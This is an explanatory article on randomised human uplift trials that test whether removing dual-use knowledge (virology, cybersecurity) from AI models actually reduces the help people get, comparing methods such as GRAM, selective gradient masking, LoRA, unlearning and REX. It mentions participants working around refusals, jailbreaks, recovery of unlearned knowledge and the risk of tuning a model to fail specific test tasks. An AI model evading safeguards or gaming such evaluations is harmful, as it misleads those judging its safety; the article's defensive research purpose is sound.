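# Human uplift trials for testing capability removal in AI models

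## What an uplift trial measures, and why removal needs one

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. Researchers call the improvement uplift. Its size depends on the comparison, since a model that helps someone a great deal compared with working from memory may hardly help compared with using a search engine. Such trials exist for programming, legal work and customer service. Safety trials test whether a model would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer system. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) defines uplift in that setting as how much the model increases a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, beyond what public tools alone allow. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*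 (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 researchers experienced in these studies, calls the name a misnomer because it implies an improvement and some trials find none.

Most uplift studies are randomised trials. Researchers randomly assign each participant either to a group that has the model or to a control group that does the same tasks under the same conditions without it. If participants chose their own group, those who picked the model might be quicker or keener, and their better results would look like the model's effect. Random assignment evens out such differences, more reliably in larger groups, and the remaining gap between the groups' results is the model's effect plus some chance variation. In misuse trials the control group is normally a search-only group, which keeps the internet and a search engine because a real attacker would have them too, so uplift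 is what the model adds to search.

The knowledge at stake is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of virology, which can help a researcher create a vaccine or an attacker design a pathogen. Knowledge of security flaws can likewise help people patch them or exploit them.

Much of the worry concerns novices, people without the training a task normally calls for, because a model might help them continue where they would otherwise have given up. There is no agreed definition of a novice, so two trials on novices can easily study different kinds of people. The pilot study in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recruited people who had never worked in a biology laboratory. For their biology tasks, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course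 in microbiology, cell biology or a related subject, and excluded anyone with a degree in the field.

### OpenAI's study of January 2024

In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI described a trial with 100 participants, which it believed to be the largest of its kind at the time. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 were students with at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus GPT-4. Everyone attempted five written tasks, one for each stage from the idea of a biological threat to its release. Expert graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which participants had used the model.

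Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI found no time savings. None of the differences was statistically significant, meaning that chance could too easily have produced them. But with about 25 people in each group, the trial could have detected only very large effects, so it is weak evidence either for or against uplift. Statistical significance also depends on the choice of analysis. OpenAI used a stricter threshold because it made many comparisons, and it notes that a single test of total accuracy, without that adjustment, would have been significant.

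Even the gain in completeness is hard to interpret, because the graders could score only the written answers. Language models write at length, while a person with a search engine may find a detail, think it important and still leave it out.

OpenAI's trial also cannot separate the effect of safeguards from the effect of expertise, because the experts and students used different models. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students used the standard version. Refusals occurred in about 10% of the students' conversations and about 1% of the experts', and students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around them. The experts' larger gain could therefore come from their expertise, the more compliant model, or both.

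OpenAI intended the study as a "tripwire", a result that would signal the need for caution and further testing, rather than as a measurement of the danger itself. Conventional significance tests guard mainly against false alarms, but the worse error for a warning signal is missing a real threat, a point OpenAI made about its own statistics. OpenAI also had no settled view of how large a gain would be dangerous, and provisionally treated an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as concerning. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, though again the differences were not statistically significant. The trial tested only written answers, and participants did not have to make anything work in a laboratory.

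Gupta and colleagues mistakenly list the study among evaluations that lacked control groups and randomisation. It had both, and it belongs in the history for that reason and because OpenAI insisted on comparing the model with existing resources. It is out of date as evidence about current models, because OpenAI tested a 2023 model without browsing or other tools and later trials have superseded it. These include biology trials with stronger models and, for computer security, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a trial with 157 participants that ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

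### Why a test score is not enough

Trials with people are expensive. OpenAI named payment for participants, software and security as the main costs, and thought most of them were unavoidable. The cheap alternative is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that a program puts to the model. A benchmark score measures how the model performs alone. What a person can do with the model also depends on whether they ask the right question, notice a wrong answer, and can act on a right one.

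*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found a gap between models' benchmark scores and how much they helped novices in the laboratory. Leading models were by then outperforming experts on several biology benchmarks. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together stand in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 4 of the 77 people with access to models and 5 of the 76 with only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked answers from classifiers do not explain the result. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but frequently produced wrong sequences and reagents for molecular cloning. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

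The models may still have helped. So few participants completed the whole sequence that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on it, and participants with models tended to get further through the intermediate steps. An analysis that Hong and colleagues added afterwards estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Nobody could have predicted that figure from the benchmark scores.

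Results on written tasks are very different. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks and found that those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On some of the benchmarks, though, the models alone did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all they could from the models. Testing a model alone can therefore overstate how much it helps people, but it can also understate it. OpenAI argued for human participants partly because a person can tailor a prompt, correct a mistake and follow up, and so obtain better information than a fixed list of questions would.

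### Three kinds of safeguard

Developers have three broad ways to keep dual-use knowledge from the wrong people, and they act at different points.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but the knowledge stays in the model, and a user who finds the right wording (a jailbreak) may still get at it. Filters are separate programs, usually classifiers, that screen the user's inputs and the model's outputs and block what looks dangerous, but they also leave the model's knowledge intact. Capability removal tries to eliminate the knowledge itself, so that a user who gets past every refusal and filter still gets nothing useful. Developers can attempt it by leaving material out of the training data, by confining the knowledge to a part of the model that they can delete, or by training the finished model to lose it.

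A trial has to keep these apart, and it is easier to confuse them than one might expect. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, tested add-on filters for biology assistants built on commercial models. Two of six configurations passed his test for restricting risky questions more than harmless ones. When he traced where the selectivity came from, it was the refusals of the underlying Claude Opus model, which contributed 55.3 percentage points; the add-on filters contributed nothing in one case and made matters 4.3 points worse in the other. Anyone who looked only at the final refusals would have credited the wrong safeguard. The same thing can happen with removal. If the model without the dangerous knowledge also happens to refuse more often, people will do worse with it, and the removal will look more effective than it is. (Mahato uses "uplift" for changes in benchmark results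 and makes no claim about human performance, so his figures are not uplift in the sense used here.)

### What a lower score after removal leaves open

Researchers have mostly judged removal by testing the model alone. *The WMDP Benchmark*, from the Center for AI Safety, introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and used them to assess a method for removing that knowledge from a model. Anthropic assessed its deletable modules by measuring how well the model predicted the next word in texts on the removed subject, and acknowledges that this does not measure performance on real tasks. Both tests show whether the model has lost knowledge, but not how much less it helps the person using it.

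A model's score can drop by much more or less than the help a person gets from it, because the person is not limited to the model. Suppose the missing knowledge is a procedure that anyone can find online. The user can paste it into the conversation, and a model whose general reading and reasoning are intact can explain it. The score has dropped, but the user still gets most of the help. This is a realistic worry, since OpenAI found that a quick internet search turned up step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips for biological threats. Or suppose novices could never use the knowledge because their difficulty lay in handling the equipment. Removing it would then lower the model's score a lot without reducing the help they get. A small drop in score might matter more than either of these if the model lost the one piece of troubleshooting advice that people could not get elsewhere.

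To find out which of these has happened, researchers need to give people two versions of the model, one with the capability (on) and one without it (off), and hold everything else equal. A search-only group shows what people can do without either version.

An invented example shows why all three groups are necessary. Novices each receive ten failed laboratory experiments to diagnose. On average, people with only a search engine solve 3, people with the on version solve 7, and people with the off version solve 4. The complete model therefore added 4 solutions, and removal eliminated 3 of those. If people with the off version had also solved 7, removal would not have reduced the help they got, however far the benchmark score fell. Without the search-only group, the researchers could not tell whether a score of 4 reflected a worrying amount of help from the off version or just what anyone can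 do with a search engine. Without the on version, they would see only 4 against 3, and might credit the removal for that small difference even if the complete model had never helped much with the task.

The closest published match to this comparison is in Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*. Anthropic compared people answering harmful biological questions with internet search only, with a model that had safeguards, and with a model that had none. The model card reports that the model without safeguards made people slightly more accurate and saved them time, while the model with safeguards changed neither accuracy nor time. The three-group design is right, but the account is only a few sentences long and gives neither group sizes nor scores, so a reader cannot tell whether "no change" means no effect or too few people to detect one. The safeguards also left the model's underlying knowledge in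 place. Gupta and colleagues retested a model after changing its training and content moderation, and found that it no longer exceeded their thresholds, but they did not remove a capability either.

As of October 2026, no published human trial compares the on and off versions of one model. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, 15 were randomised trials comparing access to a model with a control. Part of the reason no on-off comparison has been published may be that suitable models have been too weak to be worth testing on people. The largest model in Anthropic's experiments with deletable modules had 5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and the company has not applied the method to any model it sells. A private trial may exist, since three of the 16 studies were not expected to be published, for proprietary or security reasons.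 Until one is published, the three-way trial remains a design, and the evidence on how it would turn out comes from removal experiments without human participants and from human trials that did not involve removal.

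## Preparing the two versions of the model

The on and off versions should differ in a single capability. This is hard to achieve because ordinary training spreads what a model learns about virology across the whole network, and the model uses the same parameters for many other subjects.

In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud and colleagues proposed getting around this by controlling which parameters learn from which text, so that the knowledge collects where developers can delete it. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they steered learning about 20 virology-related tokens (words or parts of words) into a small set of units, then deleted them. Even after the researchers tried to restore the knowledge, the model's prediction error had risen by 0.182 on hazardous biology texts and by only 0.032 on ordinary web text.

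Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), which AE Studio developed with Anthropic, extends the idea to several domains at once. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues describe it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (July 2026).

### How GRAM works

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text and adjusting its weights (also called parameters) to reduce the error in its prediction. Most current models are Transformers, which are stacks of similar layers, each with a large block of simple units called neurons. GRAM adds neurons and controls which weights each text can change during training.

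1. Developers sort the training text into a general collection and one smaller collection for each dual-use domain.
2. For each domain they add a small group of neurons, called a module, to every layer. In the experiment with 800 million parameters, each module had a tenth as many neurons as the main block.
3. On general text, the general weights always adjust. On a share of this text (a fifth, in the same experiment) one randomly chosen module is also active and adjusts too, so that the model learns to work whether or not a module is present.
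4. On virology text, the model uses both the general weights and the virology module to make its prediction. The module always adjusts. The general weights adjust on only some batches and stay frozen on the others.
5. When someone uses the model, the operator deletes the modules for whatever that person should not have.

Virology knowledge therefore collects mostly in the virology module. In the main experiments, the general weights were frozen for only 50 to 70% of the dual-use text, although Anthropic describes them as frozen when the model trains on such text. Developers choose this proportion, and it affects how good the resulting pair of models is.

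Each module can be kept or deleted independently, so one training run with four modules gives 16 configurations. A virology trial needs only two of them, for example the model with all four modules and the same model without the virology module. GRAM is useful for a trial mainly because all the remaining weights are identical in the two versions.

### Compute Ratio

Roland and colleagues judge their models by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (higher is worse). Raw losses are awkward to compare, because loss falls quickly at the start of training and very slowly later on, so a small difference late in training can represent a great deal of computing. The researchers therefore convert each loss into training time:

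Compute Ratio = (steps the baseline needed to reach the tested model's loss) ÷ (steps in the baseline's full training run)

The baseline is an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the text. To find the top number, Roland and colleagues measure the baseline's loss about 100 times during training and fit the curve loss = A × (steps + s₀)^−α to those measurements. They then use the curve to convert a loss into a number of steps.

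As an invented example, suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and its loss on virology text follows 6 × steps^−0.1, so it finishes at about 2.39. The off version has a loss of 2.56 on the same text. The baseline reached 2.56 after (6 ÷ 2.56)^10 steps, or about 5,000, so the off version has a Compute Ratio of 5,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.5. This means the off version predicts virology text as well as the baseline did halfway through training.

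In this example the off version's loss is only 7% higher than the baseline's, so a ratio of 0.5 does not mean that the model has lost half its virology knowledge. A ratio of zero is unrealistic, because a model that has never seen a virology paper still learns much of the language of such papers from general text. A sensible target for an off version is the ratio of a filtered model, which is trained from scratch without data from the domain.

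### GRAM against separately filtered models

In the smallest test, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 26 million parameters on 2 million synthetic children's stories covering 48 topics. They gave modules to four topics, including alien encounters, and treated the other 44 as general text. For comparison, they trained five filtered models, one on general text alone and four on general text plus one topic each. GRAM's average Compute Ratio on deleted topics was 0.77, compared with 0.78 for filtering. The figures were 0.95 and 0.96 on kept topics, and 0.94 and 0.96 on general text.

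The sample stories show how such a loss appears in the model's output. In one prompt, a boy called Samuel wakes to a strange whirring noise outside his home. The model continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was in place, and just as fluently with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was deleted. If larger models behave the same way, an off version will tend to fill a gap with something plausible and wrong instead of indicating that information is missing, and a novice who believes it could do worse than with a search engine alone.

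Across the same settings, stricter separation also lowered general performance. When the general weights never adjusted on a module's topic, the Compute Ratio on deleted topics fell to 0.69, but general performance dropped to 0.90. When they always adjusted, general performance rose to 0.97 and the Compute Ratio on deleted topics to 0.89.

A more realistic experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on web text, code and scientific papers. The models had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp (a stand-in for specialised code). Each of these four domains supplied about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the training text. The researchers included ordinary scientific papers in the general collection and processed them in the same way as the dual-use papers. Otherwise, deleting the virology module might have removed the model's familiarity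 with the layout of a journal article, which would have looked like a loss of virology knowledge. GRAM roughly matched five separately filtered models on general, kept and deleted domains, using a fifth of the training compute.

Roland and colleagues also tried turning a module down gradually instead of deleting it. Performance in that domain rose steadily as they turned the module back up, while general performance stayed flat at about the baseline's level. This is the best direct evidence that the GRAM pair differs in the intended capability and not in general quality, although it only covers next-token prediction. Researchers could also use a partly turned-down module to create an intermediate version for a trial.

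The researchers then trained GRAM at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the amount of training text along with model size, and compared each model with a filtered model trained only on general text and virology. GRAM stayed close to the filtered model at every size, and the gap between deleted and kept domains widened as the models grew. They suggest that a small model gets better at virology text mostly by getting better at general English, which it can learn from any text, while a large model's improvement comes increasingly from learning the virology itself. The evidence is weaker for the largest models because the researchers did only one run each at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and at 5 billion a change in the training procedure left GRAM's performance on the kept domain higher than they had intended.

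The practical difficulty is sorting the text correctly. To test the effect of sorting errors, Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half the training text, using models of 400 million parameters. Filtering then had to treat unlabelled virology papers as general text, and its Compute Ratio on the removed domains was 0.85. GRAM kept every module active on unlabelled text and let all the weights adjust. Its ratio was 0.60, though its general performance was slightly lower (0.96 against 0.99 for filtering). This is probably because similar text, labelled or not, adjusts a module more than the general weights once the module has begun to specialise, but the researchers have not confirmed this. They also hid labels at random, whereas a real classifier probably misses particular types of text, such as a hazardous passage inside an otherwise harmless article. They list that case as an open question.

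### Other ways to make a pair

Data filtering is the most obvious alternative. Developers train one model on all the data and another on the same data without the dangerous domain. If the filter worked, the off version has never seen the removed text, so it has no suppressed knowledge that could resurface. But the two models come from separate training runs, so they will differ in many small ways unrelated to virology, and each needs its own training as an assistant. Filters are also imprecise. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a hazardous-biology classifier that caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant, and using it meant discarding more than 8% of the training text.

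Shilov and colleagues' own method, selective gradient masking, is closely related to GRAM, but it reserves a small part of the existing network for the dangerous domain instead of adding modules. Text that developers have labelled as dangerous adjusts only the reserved part, text they are confident is harmless trains the model with that part switched off, and text they are unsure about adjusts the whole network. They removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, reserving 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's main block and one of its 32 attention heads (the units that relate words to one another). At any given level of general performance, their model had less biology left than models trained with either a weak filter, which dropped biology articles, or a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method reduced training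 efficiency by 5 to 6%.

The method tolerates missed labels well. In a test that treated Spanish as the dangerous subject, the general part of the network learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000. Shilov and colleagues note that one training run produces both a version with the knowledge and a version without it, but they report only early findings on using both.

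Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) builds the pair in the opposite order. Developers first train a filtered model, then freeze it and train a small set of additional weights, an adapter, on the dangerous domain. The filtered model alone is the off version, and the on version is the same model with the adapter attached. This suits a trial of one domain well because the off version is a filtered model by construction. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, LoRA performed about as well as GRAM. It did worse when several adapters were attached at once, but a trial with one removed capability would not need that. A larger concern is that an adapter may not have room for everything a model would learn from a large body of text, and Roland and colleagues say that their small dual-use collections favoured LoRA. If the on version knows less virology than an ordinary model would, the trial will understate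 what removal takes away. LoRA also handles poor labels as badly as filtering does, and both scored 0.85 when half of the labels were missing.

Unlearning trains a model to lose knowledge it has already learned. It takes little compute and works on existing models, but in these comparisons it mostly hid the knowledge, which was easy to recover. In the children's stories experiment, an unlearning method called MaxEnt left a Compute Ratio of 0.84 on the deleted topics. This rose to 0.98 after the researchers tried to recover the topics, compared with 0.86 for GRAM. Shilov and colleagues needed seven times as much effort to undo selective gradient masking as to undo RMU, another unlearning method. An unlearned model might still work for a trial in which people can only chat with it, but the result would be weak evidence about a model whose weights anyone can download and alter.

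*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) presents REX, a method that works on existing models and is much more robust. It uses mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small blocks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. REX adds eight new experts to each layer and trains them on the dangerous domain, while training the original experts on general text to work without them. The researchers then delete the new experts and apply a light round of unlearning to what remains. Next, they put the new experts back, give the complete model ordinary instruction training (the stage that teaches a model to follow requests), and delete the new experts again to make the off version.

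That order matters because people cannot use a model in a trial until it has had instruction training. On Qwen3.5, the strongest of nine unlearning methods reduced the score on WMDP's biology questions from 83.2% to 44.1%, but the score returned to 78.3% after instruction training. With REX, instruction training raised the score from 32.4% to 42.8%. The pairs from the full procedure scored as follows (guessing would give 25% on WMDP, and MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge).

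| Model and removed domain | WMDP, on version | WMDP, off version | MMLU, on version | MMLU, off version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 81.7% | 42.8% | 80.7% | 78.7% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 78.6% | 55.0% | 84.1% | 82.5% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 76.4% | 41.3% | 73.9% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 50.3% | 27.3% | 82.0% | 81.3% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 55.8% | 29.8% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
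| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 45.1% | 34.0% | 74.0% | 73.3% |

These pairs are probably the closest to usable so far. They can follow instructions, and the Qwen and Gemma models, at 35 and 26 billion parameters, are several times larger than the biggest GRAM model. However, the biology pairs are less clean than the cybersecurity ones. The off version of Intern-S2 still answers 55% of the hazardous biology questions, so it has not really lost the capability.

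### Limits of the evidence

The only evidence for selective gradient masking, as for GRAM, is next-token prediction loss. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for a test such as WMDP to be meaningful. The section on cheaper measurements covers whether loss can predict uplift. REX has multiple-choice scores, which are closer to a real task but still test the model without a human user.

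The GRAM models have also had no instruction training. They continue a passage of text, so a participant could not simply ask one a question. Roland and colleagues do not know whether instruction training would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. REX is encouraging on this point but does not settle it, because it uses a different architecture and Jin and colleagues left life-science material out of their instruction data. Anthropic is not sure it will ever use GRAM in a production model.

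The finding that removal improves with scale is relative, because Compute Ratio compares each model with a baseline of its own size, and larger baselines perform better. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that larger models are still better in absolute terms at the removed domain than smaller ones. The absolute level matters more to a developer deciding whether an off version is safe to release. A very large model could lose most of its advantage in virology and still help a novice more than a small model that had lost nothing.

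Entanglement may be the most stubborn problem. Some dangerous knowledge overlaps so heavily with useful knowledge that any method may be unable to remove one and leave the other. Jin and colleagues found this in their biology experiments, where ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57 to 75% of the fall in the total score. On Intern-S2, before instruction training, the off version scored 68.2% on those subjects, while a model that had only been through unlearning scored 85.8%. On all other subjects the two were within a point of each other. People working with such an off version might do badly on a hazardous task because it explains basic cell biology poorly. The removal would have reduced the help they got, but it would also have made the model less useful to medical students and vaccine researchers, and the headline result would not show that.

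### Checks before recruiting

Designers can find most of these problems before anyone takes part, which takes far less effort than finding them afterwards. No two versions will match exactly, so they should decide in advance how large a difference they will accept on each check.

1. General performance should be equal. The two versions need the same tests of reasoning, writing and instruction following, plus separate tests in subjects next to the removed one, where an overall average can hide a large drop. If the off version is weaker all round, people will do worse with it and the trial will wrongly credit the loss of the dangerous knowledge. Jin and colleagues had one such pair. Before instruction training, deleting Gemma 4's cybersecurity experts cost 9.5 percentage points on WMDP and also 9.5 points on school mathematics. The error can run the other way too. When Roland and colleagues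 trained GRAM without ever activating modules on general text, its general Compute Ratio was 0.98 with the modules deleted and 0.87 with one active. An on version with that handicap would make removal look less effective than it is.

2. Refusals should be equal. Designers can put the trial's own questions, and harmless questions on similar subjects, to both versions and count the refusals. They should count "I don't know" separately, since ignorance is what removal is meant to produce. If the off version refuses more often, the trial will mistake refusal training for removal, as could have happened with the filters Mahato tested. The on version might equally refuse more. Instruction training could store the habit of refusing virology questions in the virology module itself, and deleting the module would then delete the refusals as well. People would get less out of the on version than it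 knows, and the trial would conclude that removal makes little difference. The simplest solution is to train neither version to refuse the study's questions, as with the research model that OpenAI gave its experts, and to control access to both.

3. Tools and settings should be the same, including the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message), the length of text it can handle and any access to files or code. If only the on version can run code, the trial will report the value of running code as the value of the removed knowledge. Web access needs particular care even when both versions have it, because the off version can then look up what it lacks, a problem that belongs with the design of the search baseline. Response time is worth checking as well. A GRAM model has slightly more to compute with its modules in place, and if the on version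 is noticeably slower, a trial that measures time will understate its advantage.

4. Both versions should be frozen. The designers should store the exact weights and settings before the first participant starts and use nothing else until the last one finishes. Biology trials can run for weeks, and a supplier may update a hosted model in that time. If an update improves only the on version, the trial will report a larger effect of removal than the original pair had. The removal itself should also be complete before its developers see the trial's tasks. Otherwise they may, even without meaning to, adjust the off version until it fails those particular tasks, and readers will conclude that it has lost the whole domain.

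5. The off version should be close to a filtered model on the removed domain, and the filtered model has to come from well-labelled text. If the off version keeps much more knowledge than that, people will still get help from it, and the trial may conclude that removal does not work when in fact this removal was incomplete. If it does much worse than the filtered model, the deletion has probably damaged something else, and the trial will overstate what removal achieves. The on version needs a similar comparison with an ordinary model. In one GRAM run at 200 million parameters it reached a Compute Ratio of 1.11 on the dual-use domains, better than the baseline, while REX's on versions scored 2.3 to 6.0 points below ordinary models on WMDP. An on version that is unusually good at virology will exaggerate what removal takes away from a normal model's users.

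GRAM's developers have already compared it with filtered models on next-token prediction, and a LoRA pair includes a filtered model. REX has no filtered model for comparison, because making one would require training Qwen3.5 again from scratch. A trial with a REX pair could show how much its off version helps people, but a disappointing result would not show whether a more complete removal would have done better.

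## Choosing the comparisons and the quantities to estimate

Once the two versions pass these checks, the designers can assign people to three conditions. Everyone attempts the same tasks in the same time, with the internet and a search engine. The search-only group has nothing more, a second group also has the off version, and a third also has the on version. People with a model need to keep their search engine. Otherwise the trial would measure what happens when they swap one for the other. (What "search" should include, now that search engines write AI answers, is a problem for the design of the baseline.)

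Most published trials compare only two groups. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic chose the internet as the comparison because it is the most easily accessible alternative to a model. This design measures what a complete model adds to internet access, but not the effect of removing capabilities from the model.

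A virology trial in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview seems to come closer. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a second-hand summary of the card, the trial had a control group and tested two models. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and people using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. But the two models differ in many ways, so we can't attribute the gap to one missing capability.

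Comparing the on and off groups with each other has a further advantage over comparing either with search only. People may try harder, or expect to do better, simply because they have an AI model. No placebo exists for this effect, but the off version comes close. Both groups talk to a fluent assistant through the same interface, so most of the effect cancels out between them, though not in a comparison with search only. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, recommend giving the control group the same screen layout with the AI features disabled, which helps a little.

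### The four quantities

The example from here on is an invented trial in which the success rate is 20% with search only, 24% with the off version and 45% with the on version.

- Total uplift = on − search = 45 − 20 = 25 percentage points
- Removal effect = on − off = 45 − 24 = 21 percentage points
- Residual uplift = off − search = 24 − 20 = 4 percentage points
- Share of uplift removed = removal effect ÷ total uplift = 21 ÷ 25 = 84%

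The removal effect and the residual uplift add up to the total uplift. The share of uplift removed is useful for comparing removal methods, but it is a poor guide to whether an off version is safe to release. If the on version had added 60 points instead of 25, removing 84% would still leave 9.6 points of uplift. Someone deciding about a release should look at the residual uplift first.

The share also stops making sense when there is little or no total uplift. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, slightly fewer people completed the core tasks with models than without, so the total uplift was −1.4 points. If the trial had included a third group with an off version, and 3 of its 77 people had finished, the formula would have given a meaningless share of −94%. Designers should calculate the share only if the total uplift is clearly above zero.

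Whether uplift is above zero can depend on which outcome researchers choose to measure. In the same trial, 68.8% of people with models succeeded at the cell culture task, compared with 55.3% of people without. The 13.5-point gap just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A removal trial would probably have found no uplift to remove if it counted only people who finished every task, but it might have found some if it measured success at cell culture.

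### What goes wrong with two groups

Leaving out either the search-only group or the on version makes the result ambiguous, as in the earlier example of the ten failed experiments. With only the on and off versions, a developer would see success rates of 45% and 24%, respectively. If people using only a search engine would have succeeded 5% of the time, the off version still adds 19 percentage points, and removal has eliminated just over half of the model's help. If they would have succeeded 24% of the time, the off version adds nothing.

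If the trial compared only the off version and search, the developer would see 24% for the off version and 20% for search, but wouldn't know how the complete model would have done. It might have reached 45%, or only 25%, perhaps because the tasks were too hard, the time was too short or the participants hardly used the model.

Drug researchers face a similar problem in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is at least nearly as good as an established one. *Single-stage, three-arm, adaptive test strategies for non-inferiority trials with an unstable reference* (2021) explains that researchers can easily appear to show this if neither drug has any effect in the study. They therefore add a placebo group where it is ethical. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial was capable of detecting a drug that works, a property known as assay sensitivity. *Simultaneous confidence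 intervals for an extended Koch-Röhmel design in three-arm non-inferiority trials* (2022) gives asthma and depression as typical uses of the three-arm design, because the effect of the established drug normally varies a lot in those conditions.

In a removal trial, the on version is used to check that the trial can detect a gain from using a model. If people using it do much better than people with search only, then the tasks, the time limit and the participants all left room for a model to help. A small gain from the off version is then evidence about that version, rather than just a result of how the trial was set up.

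All three groups need to work during the same period, although it might be cheaper to run two and borrow the third from an earlier trial. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that the same people, tested again six months later, would perform differently because they would be more used to working with language models. A comparison with a borrowed group would mix that change with the effect of removal.

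### Control tasks

Even with three groups, a removal effect of 21 points could arise because the off version is worse at everything. Checks before recruiting should catch the obvious cases, but they test the model alone. To test for this with people, the trial has participants attempt some tasks that need the removed capability and some comparable control tasks that do not. The results in the invented trial might look like this:

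| Condition | Target tasks | Control tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | 20% | 35% |
| Off version | 24% | 58% |
| On version | 45% | 60% |

The important comparison is the two-by-two comparison of version and task type in the bottom two rows. Removing the capability lowered people's scores by 21 points on the target tasks and 2 points on the control tasks. A general weakness in the model cannot easily explain the 19-point difference between these effects. If people with the off version had scored 41% on the control tasks, their scores there would have fallen by 19 points too. Only 2 points of the removal effect would then be specific to the target tasks, and the designers would have to conclude that they had mostly tested a weaker model.

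The search-only row is also needed to judge the control tasks. If people could solve 60% of them with a search engine alone, they could fall back on search whenever a damaged off version failed, and the damage would not show. Control tasks are informative only if the on version helps people more than search alone does.

Roland and colleagues made a similar comparison without human participants when they scored GRAM separately on general, kept and deleted subjects. They also found that deleting a module raised the loss mainly on a small number of tokens specific to its subject. This is good evidence that the removal was targeted, but a person might still find the model without the module harder to work with in ways that loss does not measure.

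Control tasks should match the target tasks in format, length and difficulty. Difficulty matters because a success rate of 45% can fall by 21 points, but a rate of 10% can fall by at most 10. It also helps to include control tasks both near to and far from the removed subject. For virology, the near tasks might involve routine cell biology and the far ones statistics or physics. If participants do worse only on the near tasks, the removal has probably also removed useful neighbouring knowledge, as happened in the biology experiments by Jin and colleagues. If they do worse on both, the model is weaker overall.

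The residual uplift estimate remains valid even if the results on the control tasks are bad. People with the off version succeeded 24% of the time and people with search succeeded 20% of the time, whatever the reason, and a regulator could still use that difference. The developer, however, could not credit the removal method for it and would have a worse product to sell. Control tasks also make the trial more expensive. Kelly and colleagues estimate that testing whether an effect differs between two situations takes about four times the sample needed to test the effect itself.

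### Setting the margin

A trial can estimate residual uplift, but it cannot determine how much is acceptable. The people who will use the results need to agree on a margin, the largest residual uplift they will accept, before anyone sees the data. If the estimate is 4 points and no margin has been set, a developer who wants to release the model can choose a margin of 5 points and a critic can choose 3, both with defensible reasons.

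Kelly and colleagues advise researchers to fix in advance how large an effect would matter in practice (the margin), and to state whether they are testing for superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence. A removal trial needs to test both whether the on version beats the off version and whether the off version beats search by less than the margin. To pass the second test, the whole range of plausible values has to lie below the margin, not just the estimate of 4 points. A result of "no significant difference" is not enough, because the range could still extend above the margin.

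Developers already commit to some thresholds in advance. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) used a score of 0.6 on a set of AI research tasks as a "pre-committed rule-out threshold", below which Anthropic could be confident that a model lacked a particular level of research ability. The two models scored 0.355 and 0.365. Anthropic also acknowledged that the line between weak and strong performance on those tasks was subjective. A margin for uplift will be subjective too, which is a reason to record the argument for it along with the number.

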